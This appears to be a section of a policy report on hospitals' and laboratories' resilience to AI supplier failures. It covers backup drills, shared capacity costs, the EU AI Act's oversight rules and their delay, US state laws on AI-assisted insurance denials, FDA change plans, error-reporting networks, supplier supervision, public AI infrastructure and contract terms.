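ECRI recommends drills that simulate long outages and partial failures, followed by a review of what went wrong. This is expert advice, and ECRI does not report how much drills reduce harm to patients.

But there is a good argument for testing backups even without that evidence, because they can break without anyone noticing, for example when a password expires or a supplier changes a data connection. Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, and staff repair any fault they find when they test it. The backup would be broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests.

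Drills also replace guesses in the plan with measurements, such as how many scans the radiologists can report in an hour without the tool. But an afternoon's drill can't show how tired they would be in the third week without it.

Backup capacity that sits idle can be expensive. Suppose a hospital expects one ten-day outage every ten years, at a cost of $300,000 a day. A backup that prevented 60% of the loss would save an average of $180,000 a year. If the backup cost $400,000 a year, the hospital would lose money on it, though this calculation does not include harm to patients.

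A hospital can make a backup more worthwhile by using it for other work until it is needed. Extra radiologists could do the weekly checks and give second opinions, which would also keep them in practice. A local server could run research jobs that can wait.

Hospitals could also share a backup. If four of them split the $400,000, each would pay $100,000 a year and save $180,000, as long as their outages came at different times. If all four relied on the same supplier, they would need the backup on the same day, and each would get only a quarter of its capacity. Each would then save only about $45,000 a year, less than half of what it paid. Hospitals that want to share a backup should therefore look for partners with different suppliers.

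## Laws, standards and public institutions

Hospitals that want to share a backup need to know which suppliers their neighbours rely on, but no health regulator is known to collect this information. A single hospital has little power to make a large company explain how its model will change or prove how quickly it could restore a service. Governments, standards bodies and publicly funded laboratories can do some of this for many institutions at once. The table gives a rough judgement of which failures each safeguard addresses.

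| Safeguard | Helps most with | Does little about | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Weak review | Withdrawal, outage, skill loss | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US state laws on insurers' denials | Weak review | Withdrawal, outage, shared error | In force in some states, due in January 2027 in others |
| FDA change plans and incident reports | Shared error | Withdrawal, skill loss | In force |
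| ECRI's reporting network | Shared error | Withdrawal, skill loss | Open to AI reports since August 2026, voluntary |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | Outage | Shared error, skill loss | Mainly finance |
| Public computers, models and databases | Withdrawal | Skill loss, weak review | Partly built |
| Contract terms | Withdrawal, costly shutdown | Skill loss, weak review | Up to each customer |

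Skill loss is the largest gap, because none of these safeguards requires a hospital to check whether its staff can still work without AI. Aviation has dealt with the same problem for longer. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research and quality, notes that autopilots led to over-trust and a loss of manual skill among pilots, and that the industry responded partly with training. US airline captains must now pass a flight check or complete simulator training every six months. A health regulator could ask something similar of endoscopists, using recorded colonoscopies instead of a simulator.

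### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

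These requirements cover noticing, judging and stopping, but not the fourth part of effective control, carrying on without the system. A triage tool with a good stop button could comply even if the emergency department no longer had anyone who could triage patients without the tool.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to developers. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the law sets no minimum time for checking an output. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. In a trial in Pakistan, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

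Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The vast majority of AI devices need this approval. The exceptions are devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class.

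Some medical AI is high-risk under the EU AI Act even though it is not a medical device. The European Commission's examples include software that prioritises emergency patients without assessing them clinically, and software that evaluates eligibility for public health care. The Commission exempts a tool that only summarises medical reports for an official deciding on benefits, provided the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. That condition may be hard to enforce, given how people review AI output under time pressure. The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, so these examples may change.

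Research tools mostly fall outside the Act, which exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research and development. The imagined enzyme laboratory could let its robot run for a month without breaking Article 14.

### The postponement

In July 2026 the EU delayed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Stand-alone systems, such as the emergency triage software, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

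An exemption for older products may matter more than the delay. If a company puts a system on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. Until then, the company can keep selling new copies. A private hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption lets hospitals keep tools that work, but it also gives companies a reason to put off major improvements.

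The rules for devices may change again before they apply. The regulation requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already protects patients equally well, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there, including those on oversight. The industry association MedTech Europe objects to parallel requirements under two laws and is trying to change this through a revision of device law. The Commission's proposal for that revision would make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

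The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Companies and hospitals must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty concerns understanding AI, so a hospital could meet it even if its radiologists forgot how to write reports without an AI draft.

### Clinicians and insurers' denials

Several US states require a qualified person to review an insurer's decision before it refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four laws from 2026:

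| State | In effect from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part, and AI must not override that person's judgement |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgement |

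A similar law in Colorado requires a qualified human to make the final decision if AI recommends a denial (EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*). In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*.

These laws apply mainly to denials, which makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval usually just costs the insurer money. They also give insurers a reason to keep clinicians who can do the work without AI. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone looked at the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of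 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

Washington's law deals with this best. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also report what percentage of their denials AI helped with. That figure measures how widely they use AI, but not whether the reviewers correct it. Regulators would learn more from how often reviewers reject the AI's proposed denials and how often patients win on appeal.

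California has extended the principle from insurance to treatment. From January 2027, hospitals and doctors must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Humans In The Loop*. Another new law requires them to monitor decision-support tools for biased effects. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned retaliation against clinicians for following or overruling AI. He argued that its standard of proof was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such cases.

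The vetoed bill would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by blaming the clinician who failed to overrule their software. British researchers call clinicians in this position "liability sinks", because they bear full legal responsibility even when the AI is at fault. Their white paper, summarised in NIHR ARC Yorkshire & Humber's *Avoiding the AI “off switch”*, proposes that AI should give clinicians information but no recommendations until governments reform product liability. This would reduce the pressure on the endocrinologist who disagreed with a cancer warning, but it would also remove advice that is often right.

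The federal government may resist state AI laws. In a 2025 order, the White House threatened to withhold funds from states with "excessive" AI rules, according to WSB Radio's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*.

### Devices that change after approval

A company can retrain AI software every few months, and a full FDA review of each version would take too long. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without applying again. Congress approved this arrangement in 2022.

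The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeds on head scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if that version finds at least 92% of bleeds in a set of scans that weren't used in training.

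Setting the pass mark in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result, but an average can still hide a new fault. Suppose the old version of the software found 92% of bleeds in every patient group. The new version finds 95% in most patients but only 75% in the 5% who have had brain surgery. It passes because its overall score is 94%. Every hospital that uses it then misses more bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery. The plan needs a separate minimum for such groups, and a hospital that treats many of these patients should run its own test.

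Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device within ten working days, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. This works reasonably well when a pump stops. When software misses a small fracture, the FDA probably won't receive a report, because the radiologist may also miss the fracture or may correct the draft and move on.

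The agency also can't collect reports about devices it doesn't regulate, and many note-taking tools are in that position.

### Pooling reports of errors

ECRI, the patient safety organisation that warned of "digital darkness", has run a confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors, including those staff caught in time (ECRI, 2026). Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of any danger.

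Pooling reports can reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise. In the earlier example, a hundred hospitals each saw one puzzling case a year from the same shared model. If staff reported one case in twenty, ECRI would receive five reports a year and might notice that they matched. But somebody at each reporting hospital would first have to suspect the AI. The reports would also have to name the underlying model and its version, because the hospitals might use it in products with different names.

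ECRI's survey suggests that many hospitals would struggle to recognise such cases. Of 124 respondents, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. Someone who encountered one error all year counts the same as someone who encountered fifty. ECRI also did not report how many AI outputs the respondents' hospitals had handled. Most respondents were quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, who may hear about more errors than their colleagues or only about the ones that staff report. The 9% corresponds to about 11 people, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The most useful result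 may be that 35% of respondents didn't know.

In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in ordinary use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names. Measuring performance directly would avoid relying on staff to notice errors. But someone would have to establish the right answers, which is the expensive part of any such test.

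The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggests that hospitals add AI categories to their incident reports and compare a tool's performance with the vendor's claims. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, bias, staff training and voluntary, anonymised reporting of AI safety events.

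The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission could make hospitals more likely to follow it. Many hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. If the Commission required a yearly drill without AI before renewing accreditation, most would probably hold one. Small hospitals might have to take staff away from patient care to do so.

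### How financial regulators supervise shared suppliers

Banks also rely on a few technology companies, and European regulators now supervise some of those companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and to make it available to the authorities.

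Three European financial authorities combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms. They consider how important those firms are, whether the firms use the supplier for critical work and how easily the firms could replace it. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 critical suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

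One authority then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. If the supplier won't cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer can't force the supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service, but this threat is weaker if the firms have no alternative supplier.

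The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury decides which suppliers could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them. A designated supplier must map what its service depends on, test the service against severe disruptions and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

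### Whether health and research have an equivalent

Health care and research have only a partial equivalent. The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, covers hospitals, drug researchers and cloud providers. They must plan how to keep working in a crisis, manage security risks from their suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. NIS2 also covers organisations that do applied research for commercial use, and EU countries may add universities.

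Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, regulators supervise cloud companies as cloud providers, regardless of how many hospitals would have to stop work if one failed. The directive doesn't list AI model developers as a category. EU countries can jointly assess the risks in a critical supply chain, but these occasional studies don't provide continuous supervision.

Britain has moved closer to the model used in finance. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 gives regulators the power to designate critical suppliers to essential services, including companies that run diagnostic tests for the National Health Service (NHS). In the United States, companies that handle patients' data for hospitals must by law protect it and back it up, but no health regulator is known to have powers like DORA's over a supplier on the grounds that many hospitals share it.

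A similar register would work well in health care. Suppose 200 hospitals buy AI tools from 40 vendors, and the register shows that 130 of the hospitals ultimately rely on one foundation model. No hospital could discover this alone. A regulator could then ask the 40 vendors whether they have tested a substitute. To limit the paperwork, each vendor could file its list of subcontractors once, so hospitals would only need to name their vendors.

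Direct supervision would suit record platforms and payment clearinghouses. Change Healthcare would have been an obvious candidate, since most of the hospitals surveyed found it hard to replace after a ransomware attack unrelated to AI shut it down in 2024. Supervising the big cloud providers would take little extra work in Europe, because financial regulators already inspect them and could share their findings.

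The case for supervising model developers in this way is weaker. Financial overseers check whether a service is secure and stays available, so they wouldn't find out that a model misreads one kind of scan. They also couldn't have kept Fable 5 running against an American export order. Compliance costs might favour the largest suppliers and increase concentration. A health regulator could start with the register and reserve inspections for developers whose models hospitals can't replace in time for urgent work.

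Research needs less supervision than medicine, because most laboratories can wait out a short failure and supervising thousands of them would cost more than it saved. A public list of the databases and models that many laboratories share, with a named institution ready to take over each one, would protect against the most serious losses.

### Public computers, models and databases

A government can also build capacity that no foreign supplier can withdraw. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes several such plans that Britain announced during London Tech Week in June 2026. They include a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that includes a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030. A separate £750 million will pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, and a £500 million fund for British AI companies dates from April. Another £36 million has already paid for Zenith, a system for scientific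 research at Cambridge.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 at the end of that week, so the announcements were not a response to the suspension. Hazell still sees it as the whole case for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can keep running by itself. He works for the centre that operates Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, so he has an interest in more public computing.

The European Union's largest plan dates from February 2025, when the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In the United States, a government task force estimated in 2023 that a national AI research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

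A country needs models it is allowed to run as well as computers. Britain had no copy of Fable 5, so computers alone wouldn't have restored it. Hazell describes one attempt to fill this gap, a coding model that the British company Cosine is training with support from the £500 million programme. Its named partners are mostly banks, defence companies and other large businesses, and none is a hospital. Swiss public universities went further in 2025 with Apertus, a language model whose parameters, code and training data are all open. Outsiders can search that data for false medical information, which they can't do with most commercial models.

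A national supercomputer could handle a lot of emergency work. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 processors. If each group of eight worked as fast as the server at Hokkaido University Hospital, Isambard-AI could produce roughly 740,000 answers an hour. But research supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue and shut down for maintenance, while hospitals need answers at any hour. Someone would have to connect the hospitals, test the model on clinical cases and agree on which research jobs would stop in an emergency.

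Public databases have a longer record of success. The Protein Data Bank's American managers estimate that determining one protein structure costs about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the more than 200,000 structures in the archive would cost over $20 billion, so maintaining it and keeping copies in several countries is good value.

### New single points of failure

A national system can itself become a single point of failure. Singapore's public hospitals lost services together in 2026 because they shared one DNS service. A national model could also spread errors. In the earlier example, a shared model made every hospital fail on one in 50 kinds of case. If half of the hospitals used a second, equally accurate model with independent errors, all the hospitals would fail together on only one in 2,500. Real models share more errors than that, but a mixture would still be safer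 than a single national model.

Public ownership doesn't remove the risk of withdrawal either. The US health department lost access to Claude because of an order from the US president. In 2024 a new British government cancelled funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer, then promised £750 million for it the following year. National systems also run on imported chips, though an embargo would affect patients much more slowly than a model's withdrawal, because installed machines would keep working.

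*AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* (Strain, 2026) focuses on who controls NHS data. Strain, who chairs the British Medical Association's board of science, uses the example of the NHS Federated Data Platform, a system from the American company Palantir that combines data from many hospitals. He argues that dependence grows through long contracts, integration into daily work and the loss of internal expertise, and that keeping the servers in Britain doesn't protect the data from American law. He recommends open standards, data that the NHS can move elsewhere, and more in-house analysts.

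Those remedies make any supplier easier to replace, so they would help even if Britain never built another supercomputer. Hazell reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defined sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices rather than owning every layer. For hospitals, public capacity would therefore be most useful as a tested second option that runs on different systems from the first.

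### Contract terms

A hospital doesn't have to wait for new laws to protect itself better against a supplier's own decisions.

The notice period should match the time the hospital needs to replace the model. Checking 300 old cases takes an expert 100 hours, or 20 weeks at five hours a week. If choosing and connecting a substitute takes eight weeks and training staff takes four, the hospital needs about 32 weeks. In its published policy, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice (less than nine weeks) before it retires a public model. A vendor that builds on such a model can promise longer notice if it has tested a substitute. The contract should at least require the vendor to name the model it uses and pass on any retirement notice within a few days.

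Under version pinning, the supplier keeps the hospital on one dated version until the hospital agrees to change. Both versions should be available for a month or so before a switch, so that the hospital can run the same cases through each. This also helps with devices that have an FDA change plan, since the agency's approval of the plan doesn't oblige a hospital to accept each new version untested. But a pinned version also keeps its faults, so the contract should let the supplier withdraw a dangerous version at once but forbid it to substitute another without telling the hospital.

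Exit terms should let the hospital take patients' data in a standard format, its own prompts and settings, and the log of AI outputs with staff's corrections. The corrections are especially valuable because they can be used as cases for testing the next model. DORA requires banks' contracts for critical services to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps working, and hospitals could copy that clause. They should also agree on the price of the supplier's help before signing, while they still have other bidders.

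The EU's Data Act already makes it easier to change cloud providers. Customers can generally start switching with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may no longer charge them for switching. However, the Act doesn't cover the cost of testing the new system.

A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get any of these terms. Hospitals often buy supplies through joint purchasing groups, which could negotiate standard terms with several AI vendors. Each hospital could then choose its own product. If a group instead put all its members on one model to get better terms, a single fault in that model could affect them all.
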